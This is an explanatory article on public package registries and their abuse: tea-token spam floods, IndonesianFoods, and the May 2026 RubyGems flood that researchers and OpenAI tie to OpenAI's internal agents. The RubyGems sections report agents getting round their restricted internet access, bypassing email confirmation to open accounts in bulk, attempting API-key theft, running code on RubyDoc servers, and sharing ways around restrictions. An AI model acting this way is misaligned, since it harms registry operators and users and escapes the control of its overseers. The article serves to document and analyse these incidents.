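# Flooding and malicious uploads in public package registries: how they work and how registries defend themselves

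## What is a package registry, and what does it take to publish in one?

A package registry is a public service that stores software packages and lets anyone download them. A package is a bundle of code, with a name and a version number, that other software can use. Most programming languages have one main registry. JavaScript has npm, Python has the Python Package Index (PyPI), and Ruby has RubyGems, whose users call their packages gems. Almost anyone can publish in these three without asking permission. That is a large part of why they grew, but it also lets some people fill a registry with junk, others hide code that steals passwords, and a few use it for free storage. In May 2026, RubyGems closed sign-ups for several days after a flood of uploads. According to Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack*, researchers attribute the flood to OpenAI's AI agents (AI models that pursue a task by taking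 many actions with tools), though RubyGems says it cannot establish this from its own evidence.

### Packages and their dependencies

Programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. Someone making a website might type `npm install next` to get Next.js, a popular framework for building sites. The npm program, a package manager that shares its name with the registry, downloads Next.js and reads its list of dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so npm follows the lists until nothing is missing. In a demonstration on the home page of vlt, a company that sells a competing registry, this one command adds 42 packages.

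Ruby works the same way. Rails, the best-known Ruby framework for websites, lists another gem, Active Support, in its metadata as a requirement, at exactly the matching version. RubyGems' *Stats* page lists jmespath, a small tool for searching through structured data, among the ten most downloaded gems, with 1.36 billion downloads. Hardly anyone installs it directly; it is mostly installed as a dependency of Amazon's toolkit for Ruby.

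Dependencies matter for safety because they contain code that runs. "Installing a gem runs someone else's code on your machine, with your privileges," RubyGems warns in its security guide. Much of a package's code runs only when a program calls it, but an install script runs automatically when the package is installed, usually for a chore such as compiling a component for the user's computer. GitHub, the company behind npm, called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). One install command used to run the scripts of every indirect dependency too.

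In July 2026, version 12 of the npm program stopped running dependencies' install scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. Upgrading blocks the quickest way for a malicious package to act, but users are still exposed once their own program starts using the package.

### How large the registries are

In autumn 2026, PyPI's front page listed 928,990 projects, 10,039,933 releases and 1,135,222 users. PyPI calls a package with all its versions a project, and each version a release. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) put the number of projects at just over 700,000 in January, and a March count in piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) implies about 737,000. PyPI therefore gained some 190,000 projects in little more than half a year after March, or roughly a thousand a day.

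RubyGems is much smaller, with 191,700 gems and 241,415 users in spring 2026, but RubyGems serves almost a billion downloads every day.

npm's home page has long given an outdated total of "more than two million packages", while the outside index Libraries.io listed 5,245,097 on its *npm* page in September 2025. Such counts also include abusive packages that the registry has not yet removed. npm once cut the total on its front page by about 2% because the old counting method still included a large batch of spam packages that staff had already deleted, according to npm's *Numerically Precise Metrics*.

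### Publishing, step by step

The route from an empty folder to a public package is short, and npm and its peers charge nothing for it.

1. Open a publisher account. RubyGems asks in its publishing guide for an email address, a user name and a password.
2. Confirm the email address. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Packaging Python Projects* tells beginners that they cannot upload until they have done so. PyPI also turns away addresses that it identifies as disposable.
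3. Get an API key, a secret string that lets a program act for the account. PyPI calls it a token and displays it only once.
4. Upload. On RubyGems this takes one command, `gem push`, followed by the name of the file. The name of the package must be new to the registry, but it may be very close to an existing one. That leaves room for typosquatting, which means publishing under a name that people easily mistake for that of a popular package.
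5. Install it from anywhere. The RubyGems guide uses a sample gem called squid-utils, and ends by congratulating its publisher that any Ruby user in the world can now install it.

Signing up takes two minutes, according to Crisalix's *Publishing, Versioning, and the Real Life of a Gem*. Once a program has the API key, it can upload packages without a person present. A script that can upload one package can therefore upload five hundred, unless the registry has a rate limit. A rate limit caps how often an account or network address can do something in a given time.

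npm also requires publishers to use either two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity on top of the password, or a token set to skip that proof, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. GitHub expects to stop such tokens from publishing directly around January 2027. Since May 2026, publishers have also been able to use staged publishing, which holds an upload in a queue until a human maintainer of the package approves it. This is a good defence against someone who has stolen a token, but it doesn't stop someone who opened the account to abuse it, because they can approve their own uploads. Without staging, a new version becomes available to everyone immediately, as reported in The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026).

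No one on the registry's staff reads the code before publication. The servers check each upload, but mostly for correct formatting. RubyGems compares the contents with their checksums (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file), makes sure that the name, version and dependencies are well formed, and confirms that the account has the right to publish under that name. PyPI rejects malformed archives and, since this year, version numbers longer than 128 characters. A harmful or pointless package can pass all of these checks. RubyGems says that most malicious releases are caught and yanked within days of publication, but they are public until then.

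The registries have few people who could review uploads. When Maria, PyPI's first support specialist, started, requests to recover lost accounts were four months behind and disputes over project names were 16 months behind. Volunteers ran RubyGems.org for years. According to LWN's *A brief history of RubyGems.org*, around 2013 they knew of a security hole but planned to fix it at the weekend because everyone had a day job, and an intruder got in during the week. The team then had to rebuild the servers and verify all of the hundreds of thousands of gem files. Some registries check publishers before a first upload, but these three built their services assuming they would not have to.

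### What yanking undoes

Publishers can yank a version they regret uploading, which means withdrawing it so that the registry no longer offers it for installation. On RubyGems, yanking has also deleted the file since April 2015. PyPI keeps the file, and its *Yanking* guide describes the feature as a "non-destructive alternative to deletion" because installers skip the release unless a project asks for that exact version. A yank on PyPI can also be reversed. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* explains that yanking is meant to stop people from newly installing the version without breaking automated installs that were set up long ago.

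This caution comes from some bad experience with deletion. Snyk's *npm passes the 1 millionth package milestone! What can we learn?* (2019) recalls that in March 2016 a popular JavaScript package called left-pad disappeared from npm after a dispute over a name, causing wide disruption, and npm tightened its removal rules. The standards documents known as Python Enhancement Proposals explain that new projects keep downloading a broken release if it stays up, but deleting it breaks every project that relies on it. PyPI's kind of yank works reasonably well for a release that is merely broken, but poorly for a malicious one, because projects pinned to that version still receive it.

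Yanking or deleting a package doesn't remove it from the machines of people who have already installed it, or undo what its code did there. Copies can also remain on mirrors, which are copies of a registry's contents that other people run for speed, as a backup, or because they distrust the registry's owner. RubyGems says several hundred services get a notice whenever someone pushes a new gem, so it tells publishers who accidentally upload a password to change it at once, even if they yank the gem right away.

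Published packages can be copied to places their publishers don't expect. In *Removing a gem from rubydoc.info*, Purcell (2015) asked for help with a gem he had pushed by mistake, because a separate website had already built documentation pages from it. The site's staff had to take the pages down by hand. The security company Xygeni reported a worse case from November 2025, in which an automatic process copied infected npm packages into Maven Central, the main registry for Java.

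### Four kinds of abuse

News reports tend to use "malicious", "spam" and "attack" interchangeably. For example, SecurityWeek headlined its report on the May 2026 flood *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, but the maintainers it quotes describe "spam activity" and a "DDoS attack", which normally means overwhelming a server with traffic. Gridinsoft describes the same uploads as part of a loop for retrieving data. These labels imply different victims, so it helps to define some terms.

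A junk package is useless to anyone who installs it, and its publisher uploaded it for some other purpose. It doesn't harm the computer of anyone who downloads it by mistake, but the registry has to store it and everyone who searches there has to look past it.

A malicious package contains code meant to harm or steal from the people or systems that run it. Sonatype (2026), the company that maintains Maven Central, logged 21,764 of them in the first three months of 2026, three quarters on npm. About a fifth stole secrets such as keys and tokens. Sonatype also sells a filter against such packages, so its totals are best treated as one firm's count under its own definition. Malicious campaigns can also be small. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes one with just eight packages, published since August 2023.

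A data-carrying package uses the registry as free storage or as a way to pass data on, a practice some reports call "stuffing". Any code inside may be harmless, and the uploader does not need a victim to install the package. Mirrors make the practice more attractive because they may keep the data after the package is removed from the registry.

In an account takeover, someone publishes bad versions of a trusted package through its real owner's account or key. GitHub writes that these attacks often begin with fake messages that trick a maintainer into giving up a login, and that the intruders then look for more credentials so they can spread to other projects. Attackers can also get in through reused passwords. When RubyGems began comparing logins with lists of leaked passwords, it found 1,166 accounts at risk. The registry's checks don't catch these attacks, because the account is authorised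 and the checksums match. Sonatype counts the takeovers of axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests, and LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, among the most successful attacks of early 2026.

A flood is a large number of uploads in a short time by one actor or campaign, whatever the packages contain. They may be junk, malicious, data-carrying, or a mixture. Account takeovers rarely look like floods, since one malicious version of a package with millions of users does more harm than a thousand versions of an unknown package. The exception is malware that copies itself. In November 2025, an outbreak of the Shai-Hulud worm on npm compromised more than 830 packages within hours, by Xygeni's count. The uploads came through accounts that the registry had good reason to trust.

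### Why AI systems depend on registries

Developers build AI software from packages, as they do other software, and write most of it in Python. Many PyPI packages are now for AI. In the piwheels count, "mcp" was the third most common word in package names, with 13,420 packages, ahead of "python". It stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data that appeared in late 2024. Another 3,914 names contained "ai" and 2,391 contained "agent". Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia are among the sponsors on PyPI's front page. An attacker who gets into a package such as LiteLLM puts programs that hold keys to AI services at risk.

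Coding agents, AI agents that write and run software, both install packages from registries and publish to them. An agent building the choir's website types the same install command and gets the same 42 packages, and their code runs with whatever access the agent has on that machine. The site skills.sh offers instruction files for agents, and one of them, *gem development*, includes the steps for releasing a gem: create an account at RubyGems, sign in, build, push. An agent with a browser and an inbox can fill in the web form, provide an email address and type the command, and the upload the registry receives looks like anyone else's.

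## What happened at RubyGems in May 2026, and who was behind it?

On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, and the registry closed sign-ups until 16 May to curb the uploads. For four months nobody could say who had done it. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the flood to AI agents that OpenAI was running internally. OpenAI confirmed the same day that its agents had used the registry.

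The three researchers published their findings through Nightingale Collective, a small non-profit group that Von Arx directs. They examined the uploaded packages, which are public, and talked to RubyGems and the documentation site RubyDoc.info. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so their evidence is good on what the agents did but poor on why. They credit another researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded to RubyGems.

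### The flood, day by day

The earliest package that Kitts and colleagues trace to an OpenAI agent dates from 5 May. The first one with "oai" in its name followed on 8 May. No one has reported that these early uploads attracted attention.

On 11 May, RubyGems began to receive a new publisher account every two or three minutes, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026), a Spanish-language account of a story The Wall Street Journal broke in September. That rate amounts to between 480 and 720 new accounts a day. The agents had found a way round the registry's email confirmation, which let them open accounts in bulk. The 2,000 packages they submitted over the two days equal about one per cent of the gems RubyGems listed that spring.

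On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld announced on X that RubyGems was dealing with a "major malicious attack". Mensfeld manages supply-chain security products at Mend.io, a company that helps secure the registry. He wrote that hundreds of packages were involved and that some carried exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), according to The Hacker News' *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026). The sign-up page now showed a notice that registration was temporarily disabled.

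By 13 May the uploads had stopped. Staff had yanked the malicious packages and blocked the accounts behind them, but kept registration closed while they tightened the limits on new accounts and set up a traffic filter with Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. *Регистрация в RubyGems приостановлена из-за массовой атаки* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep, describes this work. Gridinsoft notes that people who already had accounts could install and publish gems throughout. Registration reopened on 16 May.

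Ten days later, on 26 and 27 May, the agents published five more packages. They published another 83 on 18 June. The timeline by Kitts and colleagues lists no response from the registry to either batch, and 88 packages published on three separate days would not have stood out.

OpenAI's agents were also active elsewhere during the flood. Kitts and colleagues first saw them try to edit a public wiki on 11 May. On 12 May, the day RubyGems closed its sign-ups, an agent posted the first message on a message board inside OpenAI's Artifactory, a store for packages used within a company.

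### What people made of it in May

Socket, a security company that scans packages, examined some of the uploads that week and called the campaign GemStuffer. Scripts inside the packages fetched pages from the council-meeting websites of three London boroughs, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. The scripts packed the pages into a new gem and published it on RubyGems with an API key written into the code. Anyone who knew the gem's name and version could then download the pages from the registry. These data-carrying packages contained meeting calendars, agendas, PDF documents, news feeds and the contact details of council officers, all of it public.

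Socket's analysts saw that the packages were a poor tool for infecting people, since many had few or no downloads, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). But they couldn't tell what the packages were for. They thought the uploads might be spam, a trial version of a worm, an automated scraper that used the registry as storage, or a deliberate test of how far somebody could abuse a registry. They also wondered whether the uploader was using the council websites to show off what it could do to government systems.

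People closer to the registry saw an attack on the registry itself. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit organisation that runs RubyGems, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* has a subtitle that credits the company's own product with catching a "coordinated flood". Mensfeld had written that the packages were "mostly targeting us", and reporters understood "us" in different ways. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* took it to mean Mend, SecurityWeek took it to mean RubyGems, and Risky Bulletin's headline, *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, gave a third version. Mensfeld most likely meant RubyGems, because he also belongs to its security team. By his account in Xakep, the uploaders had tried cross-site scripting, which means planting code in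 a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who opens it. Such an attempt threatens visitors to the registry's website, including its staff, more than it threatens programmers who install gems.

A criminal explanation seemed natural because groups such as TeamPCP had spent the preceding months slipping password-stealing code into widely used packages, and Google had just reported that such thieves were selling what they stole to ransomware gangs. Mensfeld suspected something more complex was behind the flood, but admitted that he had no evidence, only a security researcher's intuition, and hoped he was wrong. According to Infobae, Joseph Edwards, an analyst at Socket, suspected an AI because of the upload speed and package names. He was right, but nobody asked whether the AI belonged to a laboratory.

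Socket's guess that a scraper was using the registry as storage came closest. The packages did what such a scraper would do, and OpenAI has since said that its agents were retrieving public information. The worm theory fit less well because the scripts published through accounts the agents had opened themselves, not through victims' accounts. The packages resembled a worm because one gem fetched data and produced the next gem to carry it.

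The idea of a deliberate test is partly right. Many package names contain "test" or "probe", and the agents were plainly trying things out to see what worked, but there is no sign that their aim was to test RubyGems. Everything published since September suggests that nobody planned to overwhelm the registry. Mensfeld's hunch holds up better than its author claimed, because on 12 May, during the flood, agents also tried to obtain other users' API keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not yet know about, apparently without success.

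### How many packages?

Published totals for the flood range from 120 to "tens of thousands". Much of the difference comes from people counting different things at different times.

| Count | Who counted | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Mensfeld of Mend.io, in Cybersecurity Help | Malicious packages that staff had removed early in the clean-up |
| More than 150 | Socket | Packages in the GemStuffer campaign, which used the registry to hold council data |
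| More than 500 | RubyGems | Malicious packages that staff had yanked by 13 May |
| More than 2,000 | Kitts and colleagues | Packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May |
| 88 | Kitts and colleagues | Packages that agents published after sign-ups reopened, in late May and June |
| "Tens of thousands" | Mend.io, as relayed by Infobae | Malicious packages, with no period or method given |

The figure of 120 was a running total taken during the incident, so the registry's later figure replaced it. Socket counted only packages whose code behaved in a certain way. At the time, The Hacker News could not tell whether GemStuffer was connected to the flood that closed the sign-up page, though Socket saw the "same abuse pattern" in both. Kitts and colleagues treat them as one event, as does RubyGems' later coverage, according to Gridinsoft's account of it.

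RubyGems staff removed more than 500 packages, but reporters often misread that figure. SecurityWeek and Xakep both gave it as the number the attackers had published. Kitts and colleagues count roughly four times as many submissions, a difference of about 1,500. RubyGems may have counted only the packages it classed as malicious and left out plain junk. It may also have counted gem names, which would give a lower total than counting uploads, because Socket saw scripts republish the same gem under rising version numbers. Either explanation would reconcile the two figures, but nobody has published the list needed to decide between them.

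Mend's figure of "tens of thousands" is much harder to match to the other counts. It is at least ten times the researchers' count, and it would have enlarged the whole registry by a tenth or more. Infobae notes that The Wall Street Journal wrote of hundreds of files and that nobody has reconciled the numbers. Mend may have included other campaigns, or counted each file or version separately. It also has a reason to prefer a large number, because it sells the scanner that it credits with catching the flood. The researchers' figure of 2,000 is the most useful measure of the flood's size because it comes with dates and rests on packages that other people can examine.

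None of the totals is a count of victims. Gridinsoft notes this about the submissions and removals, and the September findings did not show that any ordinary Ruby project was infected.

### The evidence for OpenAI's agents

Four kinds of evidence in the packages, which vary a lot in strength, led Kitts and colleagues to OpenAI. The weakest is the style of the code. The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, and it classed them as entirely AI-generated. They say only that this suggests agents carried out the attack, not whose agents they were. Even that may be too strong, because many people, including criminals, now use AI models to write code, so one person with a chatbot and a script could have produced the same result.

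The package names are better evidence of automation. Some end in ten digits that can be read as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If so, the package oaitest1778473828 was named at 04:30 UTC on 11 May. Five others, all beginning with "chatoaitest", have timestamps from about 02:24 UTC on 12 May, all within 33 seconds. That is too fast for a person typing, although an ordinary script could do it.

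The most eye-catching clue is "oai", which appears in the names of hundreds of the packages. Fifteen packages give "oai" as their author, and another lists a contact Gmail address beginning with "openai". Kitts and colleagues describe this as agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The names fit OpenAI's internal agents well, but a human attacker trying to shift the blame, or a prankster, could also have chosen them. A customer running an agent on one of OpenAI's models might get such names too, because the model could use the company's abbreviation whoever was giving it instructions. Many of the 2,000 packages also lacked the label.

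Much stronger evidence comes from a different incident. Between May and June 2026, agents took over DSEWiki, a little-known German wiki for software developers. They left around 18,000 messages there, sharing answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions, according to Xakep's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026). Three of the four people who wrote the report on that case, published on 4 September, also wrote the RubyGems report a week later. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own, so any solid link between the wiki and the gems would also link the gems to OpenAI.

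The agents that uploaded gems in June are linked to the agents on the wiki because both accessed 49 of the same files. One of the June targets was county.json, a data file on the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Two unrelated scrapers would be unlikely to share 49 files by chance unless all 49 were in heavy demand. Somebody might have copied the list from the wiki, which was public, but they would have had to find that obscure German site by 18 June, two and a half months before the researchers wrote about it.

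The overlap covers only the June uploads, which account for just 83 packages, though several press reports are unclear about this. The May agents, who caused the flood, were after other files, mostly from British local government. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers as calling these "very similar in character" to the files the wiki agents sought, a judgement about resemblance that is much weaker evidence than a match between lists.

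The way the agents fetched web pages ties the May flood more firmly to the wiki. Of the uploaded packages, 1,397 (at most about two thirds) mention r.jina.ai, a public service that retrieves web pages for programs, which the wiki agents also relied on heavily. Many packages also mention example.com, an address reserved for use in examples, which the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. Thousands of developers use r.jina.ai, and example.com is common in programming lessons, so the combination is stronger evidence than either alone. The timing adds a little support, since Kitts and colleagues first saw the agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the first day of the flood.

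Willison (2026), a programmer, also ranked the evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that reuses the report's title. Given what had come out about the wiki, he found the similar files and shared tricks the most convincing. That seems right, because the packages alone would show only an automated campaign with a suggestive label. The wiki evidence makes OpenAI's agents by far the most likely source of the June uploads and a very likely source of the May flood.

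### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI then removed most of the remaining doubt about who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes the company as saying that its agents used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". OpenAI also said it would keep investigating as part of a broader review of what its agents do "during training and evaluation". This statement is stronger evidence than any of the clues in the packages, because OpenAI could check its own logs and had good reason to deny the claim if it was false. The reference to training and evaluation also rules out the theory that a customer's agent was responsible, since both happen inside the company.

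OpenAI confirmed less than the headlines suggest. It gave no number of packages, so it has not publicly accepted responsibility for all 2,000. In its statement, it did not mention the accounts its agents opened in bulk, the code they ran on RubyDoc.info's servers or the attempt to obtain other users' keys. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had been unable to verify that attempt.

The word "benign" is disputed. It describes the tasks fairly, because collecting council calendars harms nobody, but it describes the methods much less well. They led RubyGems to close registration for four days and took up many hours of staff time. Infobae argues that a laboratory with thousands of training runs in progress has an interest in defining each accident by its intention, because the effect looks much worse. The criticism is fair but limited, because intention does matter to what the security companies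 were asking in May, whether a criminal group was preparing something against Ruby's users. If OpenAI's account is right, no such group existed.

Press counts of OpenAI's incidents also differ. The Wall Street Journal counted seven attacks connected with the company, the earliest being RubyGems, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. Reuters counted at least three relevant cases, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026). In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

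### RubyGems has not named a culprit

RubyGems has been more cautious about who was responsible than either the researchers or OpenAI. On 11 September, the day of the researchers' report, Colby Swandale of Ruby Central published *An update on the May spam-publishing campaign on rubygems.org* on the registry's blog. According to Gridinsoft's summary of the post, RubyGems cannot establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Haught also said that he did not know who had carried out the attack, according to Infobae.

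This doesn't contradict Kitts and colleagues. A registry can see which accounts signed up, from which addresses, and what they uploaded, but those records don't identify the company whose computers were running an agent. A label such as "oai" is only text that an uploader typed. The researchers learned more because they could compare the packages with the wiki, and OpenAI could learn even more because it had the logs.

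Some press reports confused the registry's account with the researchers'. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* credits RubyGems with the researchers' report and with the sentence "We believe these were authored by internal OpenAI agents", which Kitts and colleagues wrote. The mistake is easy to make because the two documents appeared on the same day, but it suggests that RubyGems had independently confirmed the attribution, when RubyGems had said it could not.

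### Who told whom

Kitts and colleagues called the attack "undisclosed" in their title. They had talked to people in the RubyGems community and understood that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible, Infosecurity Magazine reports. This account is second-hand, and someone at OpenAI could have contacted someone at Ruby Central whom the researchers did not reach. But it fits the other evidence. Haught did not know who the attackers were, and OpenAI does not claim in its published statement to have informed anyone. By September, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with RubyGems, according to La Opinión.

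Willison sees two possible explanations for the silence and considers both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't search its old logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents and find that it had also attacked RubyGems, or it knew and chose not to tell the registry. Public evidence does not establish which is true. The first is plausible for a company running a very large number of agents at once, although "oai" in hundreds of public package names should have made this incident easier to find than most.

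By contrast, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case itself the next day, with a technical report, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also published a report, according to Infobae. On 5 September, the day after the wiki report appeared, OpenAI wrote on X that it was time to set standards for when and how it shares what it calls misalignment incidents, in which agents act beyond what their developers intended. Six days later, the RubyGems case became public through someone else's work, four months after it happened.

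Infobae adds that Nightingale Collective also has an interest, since a new group gains standing by finding what laboratories have not disclosed. That is a reason to check the group's claims, and OpenAI has confirmed the central one.

RubyGems independently found the flaw behind the attempted key theft and fixed it on 9 July, 58 days after the agents had tried to exploit it. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity in May and warned the registry, staff could have fixed the flaw weeks earlier. They might also have spotted it sooner without a warning, since the packages that tried to exploit it had been uploaded to RubyGems' own servers.

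### Why the agents did it

According to Infobae, OpenAI says the agents had office tasks such as filling in spreadsheets and writing reports, lacked full internet access, and used the registry to get public information. In May, Socket was baffled that anyone would go to such trouble for council calendars that any browser can open. OpenAI's account explains this, because the agents could not simply open them.

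Kitts and colleagues write that they don't know why the agents chose this strategy or whether it worked, because they lack the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, which only OpenAI has. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell why agents given a harmless task went on to try to steal keys, or whether any of the council data ended up in a finished spreadsheet.

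The agents' choice of words may mean that they recognised the harm and carried on regardless. They named files "hack", "evil", "inject" and "exploit", which Von Arx called crazily cartoonish. One left a comment in its code, quoted by Willison, that described the script as a "malicious crawler/exfil" for Southwark's documents. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data from a system without permission. The agents may instead have been copying a convention, since security researchers habitually give such names to files that demonstrate a flaw, and models learn to write code from examples of that kind. But some comments described ways of hiding the code after it had run, according to La Opinión, and a naming convention is a weaker explanation for those. The agents' chain of thought might help to decide between the two explanations.

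It is also unclear how far the agents acted together. Kitts and colleagues call them a swarm, and on the wiki OpenAI's agents did pool answers and techniques. The package names are more ambiguous evidence. They fall into families, such as a long run made up of "oai", two letters and seven digits, another that counts up from "oailm1", and several that begin with "lamb", presumably for Lambeth. A few busy agents, each with its own naming scheme, could have produced that pattern, but so could a great many that copied one another. If one agent discovered the trick and the rest learned it from a shared message, a single leak of information led to the flood. If hundreds found it separately, the next registry would face the same problem even if the agents could not communicate.

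## Who else floods registries, and what do they gain?

The RubyGems flood would have been modest by npm's standards. Since early 2024, people have uploaded hundreds of thousands of junk packages to npm, mostly in the hope of earning a cryptocurrency. Others flood registries to climb search rankings, to catch programmers who pick the wrong package by mistake, or to claim names before anyone else can. Uploading costs all of them almost nothing, but they differ in where the money comes from and how long a package has to stay online before it earns any.

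### Tokens for dependents

Many programmers maintain widely used packages without pay. The tea protocol (tea.xyz) aims to pay them in a cryptocurrency called TEA. A developer registers a package on the tea website and adds a file, tea.yaml, that lists the digital wallets that should receive the tokens. Tea then distributes tokens every day in proportion to each package's score. The score depends mostly on the package's dependents, meaning all the packages that need it, directly or through others (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025, *Spilling the Tea*). This makes sense for honest packages, because thousands of dependents usually mean that thousands of people chose to rely on the code.

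But anyone can create dependents by registering one package, then publishing a thousand empty ones that list it as a dependency. Tea's score uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 1,000 dependents to 10,000 adds only as much as going from 100 to 1,000. That reduces what each extra package earns, but a spammer with a script can publish ten times as many. Tea also monitors sudden changes in the shape of a package's network of dependents. Wyss and colleagues find it unclear whether this would catch a spammer who releases packages at a natural-looking pace.

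The flood began in the second half of February 2024, soon after tea opened a public trial of the system. npm normally received 500 to 1,000 new packages a day, according to *Digital Detritus* by the security company Phylum (now part of Veracode). By early March, tea-registered packages alone exceeded that. Phylum put the peak at more than 48,000 packages on 8 April.

Phylum traced one of the campaigns to a GitHub user who gave his name as Jack. His script rotated through npm API keys and sent the uploads through a proxy, which hides the uploader's network address. It named packages by joining random words, and one package, far-web3-neck, acquired 7,721 dependents. Jack had also joined tea's chat server to complain that he couldn't claim a reward. He cropped the project's name out of his screenshots, but Phylum found the package through the wallet address he had given.

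Estimates of the total differ by a factor of three. Phylum's *The Great npm Garbage Patch* (2024) randomly sampled 900 of the 890,000 packages that had first appeared on npm since February and estimated that 69 to 75% of the new packages, or 613,000 to 667,000, were tea spam. Wyss and colleagues searched a complete copy of npm from March 2025, with 3.88 million packages, and found up to 207,101. They counted a package as spam only if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week (npm's estimate of what bots alone can produce), and either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on spam that did. Phylum also looked for gibberish names and implausible lists of dependencies, so it could catch junk with no traceable link to a tea.yaml file, which may explain much of the gap. The lower figure is easier to defend because anyone with a copy of npm can repeat the count, but it probably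 misses some spam.

Wyss and colleagues classed 98.6% of the 50,953 packages with a tea.yaml file as spam. The full set of 207,101 spam packages came from 5,442 accounts, and one group of 157 linked accounts published 38,064 of them.

Security companies noticed this flood within weeks. npm deleted some of the packages, but new ones arrived faster, and 93.8% of the spam that Wyss and colleagues identified was still online when they checked.

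RubyGems was flooded on a smaller scale. By Phylum's count, one user published nearly 1,800 spam gems in late February and early March 2024. *The Implications of Crypto Rewards on RubyGems.org* (Mensfeld, 2024) described a surge of empty gems that all referred to one fairly popular gem, apparently to raise its score. Maciej Mensfeld also announced the May 2026 attack, so the registry's security team had already seen a flood for profit by then.

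### Packages that publish packages

In November 2025, Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security firm SourceCodeRED, reported tens of thousands of npm packages with names like indah-ketoprak73-riris. The names combine Indonesian first names with Indonesian dishes, so he called the campaign IndonesianFoods. The packages posed as Next.js projects, and many contained the script that had published them.

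Polkovnychenko (2025), in *Big Red*, examined that script for the software company JFrog. The script deletes the setting that protects a private project from accidental publication, invents a new name and a random version number, runs `npm publish`, waits a moment and starts again. It stops only if npm returns a "too many requests" error. The Hacker News (2025) reports a pace of one package every 7 to 10 seconds, which it converts to 17,000 a day, but that interval gives 8,600 to 12,300 a day. At that rate, one computer could publish 150,000 packages in 12 to 17 days.

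*Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025), written for Socket, explains the script better than McCarty, who called it a worm and was followed by much of the press. Burckhardt argues that a spammer ran the script by hand and carelessly left it inside the packages. A worm spreads by running on its victims' machines, as Shai-Hulud did with stolen keys, but this script runs only if somebody deliberately starts it. If npm did run it during installation, it would crash because it looks for a file that doesn't exist in that folder. Most people who install packages also aren't logged in to publish any. Polkovnychenko thought the script was reusing victims' logins, and a researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News that some victims might have run it by accident. But the packages trace back to accounts that the spammers opened themselves, and nobody has identified a victim.

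Published package counts range from about 4,000 to 169,538. In OpenSourceMalware's *IndonesianFoods Worm Publishes 86,000+ Malicious NPM Packages*, McCarty lists 86,583 packages from 60 accounts and calls that a minimum. Nine of the accounts have exactly 5,250 packages each, which looks like a limit in the tool that listed them. Polkovnychenko found about 80,000, and AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* (2025) reports more than 150,000. The highest count comes from Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026).

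At the low end, Snyk's *Automated Package-Publication Incident IndonesianFoods in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) estimates 4,000 to 5,000 packages and suggests that the larger figures include extra versions of the same ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the script, which gives every upload a new name. The post also opens by quoting a Snyk executive on "hundreds of thousands of junk or risky packages".

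The most likely motive was to earn tea tokens. Many of the packages contained tea.yaml files and listed one another as dependencies, and AWS linked all 150,000 packages it found to tea. Sonatype thinks that only some were published to earn tokens and that most were meant to overwhelm detection systems. It offers little evidence for that, and a spammer who adds dependents to earn tokens doesn't need a tea.yaml file in each one.

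Endor Labs found that the junk packages had stayed on npm for almost two years, and Snyk dates the first of them to late 2023. Scanners mostly look for code that causes harm during installation, and these packages had none. Hardly anyone downloaded them, so no users complained.

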